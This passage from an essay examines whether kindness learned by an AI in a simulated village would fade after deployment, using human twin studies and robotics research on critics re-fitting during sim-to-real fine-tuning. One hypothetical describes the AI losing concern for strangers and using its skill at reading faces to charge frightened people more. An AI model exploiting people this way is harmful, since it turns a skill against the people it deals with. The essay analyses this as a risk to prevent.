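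The influence that remained was also largely the same one, since its effects in youth and at 33 had a correlation of 0.84. Together these figures imply that a home that had raised a boy's score by 4.3 points was, on average, still raising it by about 2.6 points when he was 33, or about 60% of the original effect. This is a rough calculation from a fairly small sample.

The men's comparisons with their parents show more change. Their own scores correlated with their parents' scores at about 0.75 for when they were growing up and about 0.35 for the present. They rated their parents as having hardly changed, so most of the change was in the sons.

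This evidence depends on men in their thirties remembering what they were like as boys. If brothers share a story about their religious family, the early influence of home could look stronger than it was. However, Koenig and colleagues cite several studies that questioned teenagers directly and also found strong family influence and weak genetic influence.

*Familial Resemblance in Religiousness in a Secular Society* found less sign of fading. Among 2,237 Danish twins born between 1970 and 1989, the correlations on most questions about religion were high for both identical and fraternal pairs, which indicates a large influence from the shared environment. Denmark is a secular country, so widespread churchgoing doesn't explain why these twins kept their parents' level of faith. But the effects of an unreligious upbringing can last as easily as those of a religious one, and the correlations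 reflect both.

### Politics before and after leaving home

The closest human parallel to graduation from a simulation comes from *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, 2009), which combined data on twins followed through childhood and adolescence with data on adult twins. The influence of the shared family environment on political attitudes grew markedly between the ages of 9 and 17, while genes had no detectable effect. In the early twenties, a sizeable genetic influence appeared among those who had left their parents' home, and it stayed stable throughout adult life.

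This is roughly what Byrnes would predict. If people inherit different reward functions, those differences should matter more once their parents stop shaping their surroundings. A young woman whose father's politics never suited her innate drives can find people whose politics suit her better. But people who leave home in their early twenties may also differ from those who stay, perhaps because they already disagreed with their parents.

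A more recent adoption study is harder to reconcile with his view. Adoptive parents pass on no genes to their children, so if the children still resemble them in middle age, the upbringing probably contributed. In *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, Emily Willoughby and colleagues (2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of the seven political attitudes they measured, they found that both parents had influenced their children by non-genetic means as well as through genes.

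Willoughby and colleagues found that genes had their largest effects on religiousness and social liberalism, while the parental environment had its largest effects on political orientation and egalitarianism. The egalitarianism result matters here because egalitarianism, like helping strangers, is a value about how to treat other people. The political orientation result conflicts with an older study that Byrnes cites, which found that the shared environment strongly affects which party people identify with but not how liberal or conservative they are overall.

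It seems right that parental influence tends to fade, but Byrnes's version of this claim is too strong for values. A noticeable part of what parents teach about religion and politics remains after age 30.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the argument about re-fitting, because upbringing and present reward are hard to separate in people. A woman who votes as her parents do may still have dinner with them every Sunday, and she may have chosen friends who would also approve of her vote. Leaving home rarely ends the old rewards as completely as switching off the village records would.

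### Accents, party labels and bad years on the stock market

Some things do last. In *Heritability: Five Battles*, Byrnes says that people usually keep their childhood accent and often keep their family's religious affiliation and political party. He describes the affiliations as defaults. Each party includes a wide range of views, so people can keep the label and still move to whichever of those views suits them. Similarly, the village AI might keep calling itself a friend to strangers while its idea of friendship changed to suit its rewards.

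Byrnes thinks children get their accents mostly from local friends, and that parents influence accents mainly by choosing where to live. But an accent is closer to a skill than a value, so it is weak evidence about whether kindness would last.

Upbringing can also have a lasting effect by making an option known. Byrnes's example is Churubusco, a town in Indiana where about one in 100,000 Americans lives. A child who grows up there is far more likely than the average American to live there as an adult, because the child knows the place and could easily go back. He doesn't think upbringing has this effect on obvious strategies such as being dishonest or vain, because by adulthood a person has had about 200,000 hours to try them and has either kept them or dropped them. Basic kindness is presumably just as obvious, but an unusual and effective way of helping people might not be.

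Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel's *Depression Babies* (2011) shows how slowly the effects of experience can fade. Using surveys of American households, they found that people who had lived through poor stock-market returns took fewer financial risks and were less likely to own shares. Recent returns mattered most, but they estimated that a fifty-year-old still gives returns from 25 years earlier roughly a third as much weight as the latest year's. A TD learner that corrected a tenth of its error each year would give those older returns only about 7 percent of the latest year's weight.

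People might learn with a step size that shrinks as they get older, which would make the effects of early experience last longer. But the investors who had seen bad returns were also more pessimistic about future returns, so some of what lasted was a prediction about the stock market, which belongs to the world model, rather than a dislike of risk.

The effects of reward can also outlast the reward itself in laboratory experiments, at least for a short time. In *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) showed 86 adults fields of moving coloured shapes. A cue told them whether to judge the colour, the shape or the direction of movement. Correct answers had an 85 percent chance of earning money under one of these rules and a 15 percent chance under the other two.

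After nearly 600 trials and a six-minute break, the participants did another 192 trials, knowing that they could no longer earn anything. They were still faster and more accurate under the rule that used to pay. Their odds of a correct answer were about 15 percent higher under that rule than under the others, compared with 19 percent higher when they could still earn money. However, the test came only a few minutes after the rewarded trials, and the participants may have become better at using the rule without wanting to use it more than the others.

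### Sotala's case from therapy

Of the exceptions, childhood phobias come closest to a lasting valuation. Kaj Sotala, who writes about emotional learning and coaches people using therapy methods, raised them in the comments on *Heritability: Five Battles*. Therapists often trace an adult's fear to a particular childhood event, and working on the memory of that event often helps. This seems to conflict with twin studies, which find little effect of childhood environment on adults.

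Sotala suggested that genes might influence how people react to events that happen in nearly every childhood. For example, some children may inherit a tendency to pay close attention to snakes and spiders. In almost any home, such a child will sooner or later be frightened by one. If a phobia results, it will look heritable and not much affected by parenting, even though a particular experience started it.

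He gave an example from his own childhood. Some older children made up a story about a man who was kidnapping children. He thinks most of the others soon forgot it, but he was so frightened that he asked his parents to move. As an adult he still had minor anxiety that seemed to come from the story. He supposed that something else would have frightened him just as much in another neighbourhood.

Byrnes said he would have given much the same explanation. That explanation limits what we can conclude from a low estimate for the shared environment. If every home would have affected the child to some degree, and the child's genes determined how strongly, then the effects of an early experience can last for decades without making siblings more alike.

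The two disagreed more about what keeps the fear going. In Byrnes's picture, a childhood experience forms a connection in the amygdala, which he calls "Synapse S", between the idea of spiders and a fear reaction. When the adult sees a spider, that connection produces the fear without relying on the memory. Going over the memory in therapy works because it activates the connection in a safe setting, where the brain can remove it or learn something to counteract it. Byrnes also pointed out that many people recover through therapies that don't involve childhood memories.

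Sotala replied that memories sometimes play an active part. The clearest case is a flashback, in which somebody seems to relive a trauma. He also described a person who rarely gets to speak because they wait so long to be sure everyone else has finished. When a therapist asks what would be bad about speaking sooner, the person says it would be unfair, and then remembers their father interrupting them and acting as though they had interrupted him. But Sotala agreed that in other cases no memory comes up, only a general expectation built from many experiences. Byrnes had already conceded that both kinds of process might exist.

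On either account, something learned in childhood has lasted into adulthood without the event that produced it. The person who waits too long to speak is especially hard to explain by re-fitting, because they keep practising a principle that puts them at some disadvantage in almost every conversation. Byrnes could answer that the principle still brings reward, since each time they hold back they can feel that they are behaving better than their father did. That may be true, but one could propose a hidden reward for any value that lasts, so we need some independent way to detect it.

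A phobia may last simply because it prevents the experiences that would correct it, as with the dogs that kept jumping after the shocks had stopped. Such fears may instead be harder to unlearn, though a review quoted in the comments on *Heritability: Five Battles* gives evidence against this. Early experiments had suggested that people lose a learned fear of things like snakes more slowly than other learned fears, but most of the positive results came from one laboratory, and a large majority of studies found no difference. These studies tested fears that experimenters had created, however, and a real phobia could be harder to lose.

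### What twin studies leave out

Twin and adoption studies only measure differences between people. If every family in a study teaches its children not to torture animals, and every child learns this for life, the estimated effect of the shared environment will be zero. So a low estimate can't show that values common to nearly all homes would disappear without support.

The estimates also apply only to the range of homes in the study. Byrnes notes that they offer little evidence about extreme neglect, new technologies or parents with very rare skills. He finds it plausible that somebody raised by the therapist David Burns would learn to handle emotions unusually well and benefit for life. A childhood inside a simulation would be much stranger, and its designers might be much better or worse at their job than ordinary parents.

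Parents may also have large effects that differ from child to child. The Association for Psychological Science's *Myth: Children Raised in Similar Ways Have Similar Personalities* interprets the research on parenting this way. If a strict father makes one son obedient and the other rebellious, he has influenced both without making them alike. An upbringing whose effects are lasting but unpredictable is not much use to engineers as a safety method.

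One critic of twin studies, writing in The Psychologist, objects that they assume genes and environment are independent. If parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins just because they are identical, the method will overestimate the influence of genes and underestimate that of the home. Researchers have tested this by studying parents who were wrong about which kind of twins they had. Byrnes quotes the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer, who considers the assumption at least reasonable but recommends some scepticism.

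### Is it TD learning that makes parental influence fade?

Even if the estimates are accurate, they don't show how people's values change. TD learning predicts that a value will fade if reward doesn't support it, but other processes could produce the same pattern.

The child may never have acquired the value. Parents control some of a child's rewards but not the reward function, so a teenager may go to church only to avoid an argument. Koenig and colleagues' results count somewhat against this explanation, because private matters such as prayer and the importance of faith followed much the same pattern as public ones such as attending services. If the explanation is still right, the human evidence is less discouraging for simulated upbringing than it looks, because engineers write the reward function and might instil a value that parents can't.

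Another explanation is that the reward function changes with age. Some genetic effects appear only at puberty or later, and these could alter what a person finds rewarding, wherever they live. Learning would then re-fit the person's values to new innate drives, and moving away from home would contribute little to the change. An AI with a fixed reward function wouldn't undergo this kind of change.

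To test whether new surroundings or maturation changes people's values, researchers could follow identical twins who leave home at different ages. If surroundings matter, the twins' values should diverge when one leaves home and converge after the other does. If maturation matters, both twins' values should change at about the same age.

People may also change their values because they hear new arguments or copy people they admire. Byrnes thinks copying depends on innate social rewards, so he could fit it into his theory. But somebody who gives up a religion after reading about geology may mainly have revised their world model.

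Separating this from re-fitting would take a different study. Some universities assign roommates randomly, so researchers could compare students who meet similar people and hear similar arguments but have more or less rewarding experiences with them. The researchers would need to measure students' private values before the students left home, then record what happened whenever the students acted on those values. If TD learning is responsible, then among students who have learned the same facts, commitment to helping strangers should weaken most in those whose attempts to help were disappointing. Students who never got the chance to help should change much less.

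## What happens to a simulation-trained critic when a robot goes on learning in the real world?

Robots are easier to study than a student who has left home, because researchers write a robot's reward function, know its learning rule, and can look up its critic's estimate for any situation. Most robots stop learning when they leave the simulator, but some research groups train an actor and a critic in simulation, put both into a real machine, and let them keep learning, as the village AI's engineers would.

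One example is a remote-controlled race car that has to park on a marked spot as quickly as possible. It learns to do this in a simulator, but on a real floor it often overshoots because the simulator's model of drifting is inaccurate. The critic presumably assigned a high value to arriving fast because in the simulator that led to being parked. If the car goes on learning on the real floor, TD errors should lower that value but leave the value of being parked unchanged.

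*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 real-world runs with three robots, each trained first in simulation and then on hardware. One is the car. Another is a Franka Emika Panda arm that uses small greyscale camera images to find, grasp and lift a cube. The third is a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that follows joystick commands. All three did well in simulation but worse in reality. The arm, for instance, usually found the cube but often failed to pick it up.

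The robots learned with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method that stores past experience in a "replay buffer" and trains on random samples from it. The researchers wanted to know which details make learning work after the move, so they changed them one at a time:

| What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Updated the actor as often as the critic, at the same learning rate, instead of once per 20 critic updates at a lower rate | None of the three robots improved |
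| Began learning at once, without first collecting 1,250 to 5,000 steps of real experience under the old policy | The walking robot and the car got worse at first, but the arm learned anyway |
| Kept the simulator's data, as half of each training sample at first and none after five episodes | Learning became faster and more stable |
| Trained the walking robot in 128 varied copies of the simulator instead of 8,192 | It did about as well in simulation but much worse in reality |

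With the best settings, the arm picked up the cube almost every time after about ten minutes of real-world training, and the car parked faster and more precisely after 20 trials. Each comparison used only three random seeds per robot, but the failure in the first row occurred on all three robots.

The last row should worry anyone who plans to test AI designs in a simbox, because two versions of the walking robot scored similarly in simulation and only tests on the real floor showed which was better.

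### When the actor moves too soon

In the earlier examples, the village AI's valuations fell smoothly and its choices changed with them. A robot with a separate actor can start to behave badly before its critic has finished re-fitting, because the actor learns from the critic's current estimates even when they are very inaccurate.

For a given policy and a given stock of experience, the critic has a resting point at which it would stop changing. New experience from the real world moves this point, so the critic starts at some distance e from it. Suppose each critic update shrinks the distance to a fraction q of what it was. After M updates, qᴹe remains. The actor then takes a step based on a critic that is still partly wrong. As and colleagues show that, to a first approximation,

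error in the actor's step ≤ β × C × qᴹ × e

where β is the actor's learning rate and C measures how strongly its step responds to errors in the critic.

If q is 0.9, one critic update leaves 90 percent of the critic's error, while 20 updates leave 12 percent. In tests that moved robots between simulators, the researchers also cut the actor's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00001. Together, these two changes would make the bound about 220 times smaller.

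Without the slower actor and the other changes, the critic's errors can compound. The actor learns to favour an action that the critic overrates, which takes the robot into situations the critic has been trained on even less. The experience it collects there moves the critic's resting point again. When the researchers altered the physics of a simulated race car, the ordinary method produced a critic that overrated many actions while the car's driving kept getting worse. With the changes, most of the critic's errors stayed near zero. The derivation assumes that every update brings the critic closer to its resting point, so it explains why delay can help but doesn't guarantee that it will.

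The village AI could have the same problem. In its first weeks outside, its critic would be wrong about many things at once, and its actor might learn from those errors to stop helping strangers. This could happen even if helping real strangers brought as much reward as helping villagers. Once the AI stopped, it would get no experience that could correct the mistake. So real-world reward may be necessary for a value to last, but not sufficient.

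### The drop at the start of fine-tuning

Researchers had already seen this kind of collapse in learners that train first on a fixed set of recordings instead of in a simulator. After this "offline" training, the learners continue training "online" on their own experience (fine-tuning). Many get worse as soon as fine-tuning begins.

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, traced one version of the problem to pessimism. A learner that has only recordings can't test its value estimates for actions missing from them, so designers often make its critic pessimistic about those actions. A popular method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), can make the critic so pessimistic that its estimates fall far below the true values.

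Suppose a good action is worth 0.9 and a bad one 0.4, but the pessimistic critic values them at 0.2 and 0.1. The ranking is correct, so the robot behaves well. Then the robot goes online, happens to try the bad action, and receives 0.4. If the critic corrects half of its error, its estimate for the bad action rises to 0.25. That is higher than its 0.2 estimate for the good action, so the actor shifts toward the bad action.

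In Nakamoto and colleagues' experiments, the CQL learner's average valuation jumped when fine-tuning began, and its performance recovered as its valuations returned to a realistic scale. Their own method stops pushing a valuation down once it falls below the return that the recorded behaviour achieved. Across 11 tasks, its average score rose from 44 to 90 out of 100 during fine-tuning, while CQL's rose from 42 to 71. On a task that required turning a pen in a robotic hand, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13.

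The task and its reward did not change at the switch. CQL lost behaviour that was still rewarded, because its value estimates were on the wrong scale.

These learners kept training on the old recordings along with their new experience. An AI that had left its simulated village might no longer have such recordings. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied this situation in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*. On a simulated kitchen task without the old data, the success rates of CQL and another common method fell to nearly zero and never recovered. The researchers call a temporary drop "unlearning" and a practically permanent one "forgetting".

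The researchers also measured the critic's TD errors on both kinds of data. The errors on new experience stayed small however much old data the learner kept, but the errors on old data grew as the researchers removed more of it. This is direct evidence of re-fitting, since the critic came to fit the new experience and stopped fitting the old data.

The critic also came to undervalue the new experience. Its targets included its own estimates for unfamiliar next steps, which offline training had pushed down, so low estimates produced more low estimates. The simulated race car's critic had instead made estimates that were too high. Both errors began when the learner relied on estimates for situations where it had little experience.

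Zhou and colleagues proposed a simple remedy: the robot collects about 5,000 steps of new experience with its old policy before it resumes learning. They tested this on a real Franka arm that had to insert a block with pegs into a frame. After offline training on recordings, the arm succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After another 18 minutes, 11 of them spent collecting the new experience, it succeeded in all 20. A strong competing method, which learned online with the same recordings but without offline training, had no successes after 50 minutes.

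Later, *ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) varied the length of the warm-up on simulated tasks and found that warming up didn't consistently prevent the collapse. Penalising the critic for departing from its old estimates slowed its change, but performance still collapsed. The speed of re-fitting therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the researchers don't rule out that an unstable critic contributes.

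Their solution is to penalise the actor early in fine-tuning for departing from its starting policy, and to reduce this penalty steadily to zero. This preserves the old behaviour while the critic adjusts, then lets the actor follow real reward. On six simulated tasks, the method greatly reduced the early drop and gave the best average success rate at the end.

*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and Precup, 2026) found another cause in the actor. Many methods train part of the actor to imitate the available data. Once the old recordings are gone, that part imitates the actor's own narrow recent experience, and the actor soon loses the variety of behaviour it began with. The critic then gets too few different actions to learn much from. Freezing the imitating part substantially improved fine-tuning across seven groups of simulated tasks.

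Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, do without an old critic. They train only an actor offline, by imitation, then add a new critic and run a warm-up on the old data for 0.5 percent of the training steps. On simulated manipulation tasks, this worked about as well as keeping the old critic, and sometimes much better. On one set of puzzles, it raised one algorithm's final success rate from under 40 percent to about 70 percent.

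Zhou and colleagues found that keeping the old critic sped up learning in mazes, where the recordings covered a wide range of situations, but brought no extra benefit in some other tasks. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a new critic that starts from scratch often disrupts the policy early on, so its method first trains the critic on some online experience.

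Still, the result of Li and colleagues shows how far behaviour can be separated from valuation. Engineers could move the village AI's habits into the real world without any of the valuations behind them. The AI would start out helping strangers, and a new critic would then learn from real reward whether it should continue.

### What happens if the critic is frozen?

Engineers who want to keep the AI's old valuations might instead freeze the critic while the actor goes on learning. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SLowRL* with the controller of a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had learned to trot and jump in simulation.

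The method leaves the network's original weights unchanged and trains a small correction that is added to them. If W₀ is a layer's original table of weights, the layer uses W₀ + BA, where B and A are much smaller tables. In the smallest version, called rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row. For a layer with 500 inputs and 500 outputs, W₀ has 250,000 numbers, while B and A together have 1,000. Rank 1 worked better than ranks 2, 4 and 8, and cut the number of weights to train by about 99 percent.

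The researchers then compared applying these corrections to both the actor and the critic with applying them only to the actor, so that the critic kept the values it had learned in simulation. The robot with the frozen critic never learned a good gait. At the end of training, its critic's loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.2, compared with 0.007 for the critic that could adapt. That is about 29 times higher, though the paper calls it a difference of two orders of magnitude.

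The actor in this experiment learned by proximal policy optimization, a policy-gradient method that compares each result with the critic's prediction. A frozen critic keeps predicting the results the robot would have had in the simulator, so it can make a useful action look like a failure or a bad one look like a success, and real experience will not correct it.

This comparison apparently used two simulators with different physics rather than the real robot. The researchers tested the full method on hardware only for jumping. With both actor and critic adapting, the average reward rose from −19 to −7 in an hour, while ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights levelled off near −15.

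The result is evidence against freezing the critic as a simple way to preserve values, but it is weaker evidence than it first seems, because the researchers count it as a failure if a robot doesn't adapt to its new world. Someone who wants an AI to stay kind might be pleased if it didn't adapt to a world that rewards kindness less. Freezing the critic is still a problem because its estimates reflect both which outcomes are worth reaching and how to reach them. The village AI's critic might rate leading a traveller to the ford highly because the village ford was safe. If engineers freeze that estimate to preserve the AI's concern for travellers, they also preserve the mistaken assumption that other fords are safe.

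### A simulated value function as a guide

In *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025) partly avoid this problem by keeping the value function from the simulator, V_sim, and using it to judge where the robot should be a few steps from now. The robot then learns from real experience how to get there.

The robot looks H steps ahead and tries to maximize

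r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_(H−1) + γᴴV_sim(s_H)

The first H terms are real rewards. The last is the simulator-trained critic's value for the state the robot reaches, which stands in for all later reward. Yin and colleagues get this objective by adding the standard shaping bonus, γV_sim(s′) − V_sim(s), to every reward and cutting the sum off after H steps. The cut-off stops the bonuses from cancelling out, so the critic's values from simulation have a lasting influence.

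They set H, the number of steps the robot looks ahead, as low as 1 and 4. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, the simulator's valuation has a weight of 0.96 when H is 4 and 0.37 when H is 100. With a large enough H, the robot would in effect pursue only real reward.

The researchers tested this on a real Franka arm with five tasks: hammering a nail, fitting a table leg into a hole, and pushing a puck, a towel and a squishy ball. Their simulator was badly wrong about some of these, for example treating the towel and the ball as pucks. Policies taken straight from simulation did poorly. With the value function from simulation as a guide, the arm reached 100 percent success at hammering and pushing within an hour, and 70 percent at fitting the table leg within two hours. This method was faster than ordinary fine-tuning and avoided the early collapse. Shaping bonuses without the short horizon did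 worse.

Values learned in simulation helped here, although a frozen critic had ruined the robot dog's training. The paper's explanation is that the values needn't be accurate as long as they rank situations usefully. For example, holding the hammer above the nail is better than holding it off to the side, even if the simulator is wrong about how hard the nail is to drive. The simulated values may have ranked situations less well for the running dog, because its balance depends on exact physics. This is only a plausible guess, since the two studies also used different robots and algorithms.

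The theory requires that, in every situation, the robot has some action for which

real reward + γ × V_sim(next situation) ≥ V_sim(present situation)

on average. In other words, some real action must live up to what the simulator promised. If this holds, along with some limits on the other errors, even a short horizon can give nearly optimal behaviour.

The condition can survive a large change in physics, but a fall in reward can break it. A motor with more friction may need a stronger push to reach the same position, but if the position is still reachable, the guarantee still holds. Now suppose the village AI is standing in front of a stranger, a situation that has a V_sim value of 1. In the real world, helping brings 0.2 and ends the episode, while going to market would bring 0.5. Neither reaches 1, so the condition fails and the guarantee no longer applies.

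The guide would still affect what the AI did. When the AI saw a stranger in the distance and looked one step ahead, it would value being at the stranger's side at 1 and being at the market at 0.5, so it would walk over to the stranger. It would keep doing this however many meetings brought less reward than predicted, because nothing corrects V_sim. Once there, it would act on the real rewards available, and would leave for the market if it still could. So a guide of this kind could preserve the village AI's interest in strangers without making it help them.

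Besides values, a robot can learn useful ways to explore in simulation. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained exploration policies in a simulator, then let a real arm learn from the data those policies collected. This approach solved a puck-pushing task in all six trials, while a policy trained on the task in simulation and transferred directly solved it in none. The exploration policies only had to touch and move the puck in informative ways, which takes less precision than pushing it to a target.

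### The physics changes but the task does not

Wagenmaker and colleagues explicitly make an assumption common in this research, that the simulator and the real world have the same reward function and differ only in which events follow which actions. Yin and colleagues set up their problem in the same way, and the robots in the study by As and colleagues had the same goals before and after the move. In the offline work, Nakamoto and colleagues list as a limitation that they used a single task in both phases.

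The race car, for example, learns that braking late no longer gets it parked, but being parked is still worth as much as before. So the experiments show that a critic re-fits when old methods stop working, and that the robot's behaviour may collapse while this happens. TD learning predicts that a robot would also stop valuing a goal that the real world no longer rewards, but the experiments don't show this, so a robot that parks badly for an hour and then recovers isn't evidence that an AI would lose its kindness.

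To test that, researchers would need to change the reward and the physics separately. They could train an arm in simulation to do two jobs, sorting cubes into a bin for a reward of 0.5 each and handing back objects that a person has dropped for a reward of 1. Then they could divide copies of it into four groups:

| | Handing back still brings 1 | Handing back now brings 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same physics | Valuation should stay near 1 | Valuation should fall towards 0.2 |
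| New physics | Performance may drop, then recover | Performance may drop, and the arm should come to prefer sorting |

The researchers would have to run the top row in the original simulator, but they could run the bottom row with real arms and people. After every episode, they would record the critic's valuations for a fixed set of filmed scenes, to distinguish a change in valuation from clumsiness in the arm's movements. They would also need to make the arm hand something back occasionally, even after it had come to prefer sorting.

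If the argument about re-fitting is right, the value the critic assigns to handing objects back should fall in both groups on the right. How far it falls should depend more on how many objects the arm has handed back than on how long it has been running. If the value stayed near 1 after hundreds of rewards of 0.2, something the simple theory leaves out would be keeping it high.

An arm rewarded for returning dropped objects doesn't care about the person who dropped them, so its value would still be far from a social one. A closer test would give the arm a fixed detector for signs that a person is pleased, such as a smile or thanks, and use the detector's output as the reward. Simulated people would always show pleasure when the arm helped them, but real people would do so only some of the time. The reward function would be the same in both worlds, as it might be for an AI with humanlike social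 drives. Researchers could then see whether the arm kept helping people who didn't smile, learned to pick out those who did, or found an easier way to make people smile.

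## Why might useful skills fade more slowly than unsupported values?

Besides its values, the village AI learned practical skills before it graduated, such as bandaging a cut, navigating by the stars and telling from a face whether somebody is frightened. If the argument about re-fitting is right and real strangers bring the AI less reward than the villagers did, its concern for them will fade sooner than these skills, gradually leaving it capable but no longer kind.

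### Correction, disuse and interference

A learner can lose a skill or a value through correction, disuse or interference. Correction happens when new experience contradicts what it has learned, as when a disappointing reward lowers a valuation. Disuse means that an ability decays because the learner never uses it, although nothing has contradicted it. Interference happens when training on one task changes weights that another ability depends on. When interference destroys an ability quickly, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

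Each time the AI acts on an unsupported value, it receives an error that corrects the value. But if it goes six months without seeing a wound, it receives no error that would change how it ties a bandage. The skill probably won't fade from disuse either, since numbers stored in a computer don't decay with time unless somebody programs them to. It could still fade through interference, where learning about one situation changes weights used in another. Values are exposed to interference too, because a neural critic uses the same weights for many situations. So if the AI keeps acting on an unsupported value, both correction and interference can change it, while only interference is likely to change an unused skill.

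Many skills stay in use because they help with almost any goal, so they keep bringing reward after the AI's goals have changed. Finding north, for example, is as useful for getting to market as for guiding a lost hiker.

Knowledge has a further advantage because the world model learns from prediction errors, not from reward. Suppose the AI has learned that a ford floods after rain. This is true whatever the AI values, so if the AI forgot it but still used the ford, it would soon make a wrong prediction and learn it again.

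The same process removes knowledge that was true only in the village, but knowledge that stays accurate lasts, much as a value lasts where reward supports it. If real fords stay shallow after rain, prediction errors will correct the world model just as TD errors correct the critic. The world model may even adjust faster, since the agent always has something to predict but often receives no reward.

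Some skills belong mainly to the actor, which does learn from reward. If bandaging strangers repeatedly brought disappointing rewards, the AI would become less likely to do it. But those rewards shouldn't teach the AI to bandage badly, because a bad bandage would presumably bring even less reward than a good one.

### Reading faces and caring about them

Suppose the AI learned two things from the same meetings in the village. Its world model learned to recognise fear in a face by predicting what each villager would do next. Its critic learned to put a high value on helping frightened people. In the real world, helping them brings less reward than going to market.

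At first the AI does worse at both. Real faces are subtler than simulated ones, so it recognises fear seven times out of ten instead of nine. But it uses each mistake to correct its world model. If a man it took to be angry bursts into tears, it learns that a furrowed brow can also mean sadness.

Meanwhile, each act of help disappoints the critic, until the AI prefers the market and starts walking past.

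The AI keeps getting better at reading faces, because it meets dozens of people a day at the market and earns more if it can tell how badly a buyer wants something. After a few months it might recognise fear better than it did in the village, and it uses this skill to charge frightened strangers more.

The result depends on where the AI works. If it had gone straight from the village to an automated warehouse, it would have met no strangers, so it would have had no chance to correct its valuation of helping or to practice reading faces. Interference from warehouse work could have damaged either the value or the skill, and there is no obvious reason to expect the skill to last longer. If the skill faded first, the AI would still put a high value on helping frightened people but could no longer tell who was frightened.

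### How long do unused skills last in people?

People do lose skills through disuse. Psychologists usually measure the loss by training volunteers, waiting, and testing them again. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 178 such results, mostly from laboratories, and expressed each loss in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary.

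People tested within a day had lost essentially nothing. Those who had gone more than a year without practice had lost about 1.3 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average person did worse than about 90 percent of people fresh from training. (The abstract gives this loss as 1.4, but the paper's table gives 1.27, based on only three results.) The loss didn't grow steadily. It was about 1.5 standard deviations after one to two weeks and 0.65 after one to three months, perhaps because the studies at each interval tested different tasks.

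Some of the early loss may have been of facts rather than skills. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the analysis using only studies of skills that involve movement. In the first week, accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 1.01 over roughly the same period in the original analysis. After more than a year, it had fallen by about 2.5, based on only seven results.

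*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which appears to draw on the same collection of 457 reports, estimates that people who don't use a skill lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months if the test measures accuracy, 13 months if it measures speed, and 11 months if it measures both. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations for workplace-relevant training, and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of disuse.

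Whether an unused skill fades more slowly than a value depends on how often reward corrects the value. With a step size (α) of 0.1 and one encounter a day, an old value moves halfway to the new reward in about a week. With an α of 0.01 and one encounter a week, this takes 69 weeks, and by then a person would have lost more than half of an unused skill. These step sizes are only illustrations, but they show that either the skill or the value can fade first.

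Tatel mentions a group of medical students of whom only 5 percent could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification. Most of them presumably still wanted to save lives, so in this case a human value probably outlasted a skill.

Arthur and colleagues also found that the average skill loss was 0.94 standard deviations when the later test used the same setting and procedure as the training, and 2.07 when something about the test had changed. Only four results came from changed conditions, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The finding still matters for skills trained in simulation, because a simulated village and a real town differ far more than two laboratory rooms do.

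Poor performance after a long break can also make a loss look more complete than it is. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that he relearned lists of syllables faster than he had first learned them, even when he could no longer recite them. The same effect complicates research on skills, because people may relearn during a retention test that allows several attempts. Tatel therefore warns researchers to separate retention from relearning. However, Tatel also cites military research in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore what soldiers had lost.

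Quick relearning doesn't distinguish skills from values. Mice that had stopped responding to a tone through ordinary extinction relearned their response within a few trials once the sugar returned. An AI might similarly regain an old value quickly if real-world reward began to support it again.

### Game-playing agents that forgot what came later

Neural networks can lose skills even without a long break from practice. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) studied agents that had already learned part of a task and were then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. The agents lost abilities in situations they didn't visit early in fine-tuning.

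One agent learned to play NetHack, a game set in a dungeon with many levels, by imitating a rule-based program. It scored just over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level, so when it began learning from the game's reward, it practised mostly there. Its play deteriorated and didn't recover.

Another agent learned to play Montezuma's Revenge from Room 7 onwards, then had to start from the first room. While it learned the early rooms, its success rate in Room 7 fell considerably. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached Room 7 again, but never returned to its old level.

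A simulated robot arm did no better. It could already pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, but it first had to learn to hammer in a nail and push an object into place. By the time it could do these, it had forgotten the other two tasks, and it relearned them slowly. Overall, it did about as well as an arm trained from scratch. It also ended up pushing the object around the wall in a different way than before, so it seems to have learned that task anew.

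Room 7 worked the same way as before and getting through it still earned points, so no reward had contradicted these skills. The agents lost them through interference alone, which is a serious problem for the idea that skills last simply because nothing corrects them.

Wołczyk and colleagues largely prevented the loss of pretrained skills. Their best method for NetHack penalised the agent for choosing different actions from its pretrained version, which raised the score to over 10,000. They applied such methods only to the actor and left the critic free to change. An AI that learned this way would keep its old skills while its valuations re-fitted to real-world reward.

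They also found a case that is hard to classify. In Sokoban, a puzzle level in NetHack, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Solving it brings no immediate reward but unlocks equipment that helps a great deal later. Without protection, the agent stopped solving the puzzle and pursued strategies that brought reward sooner.

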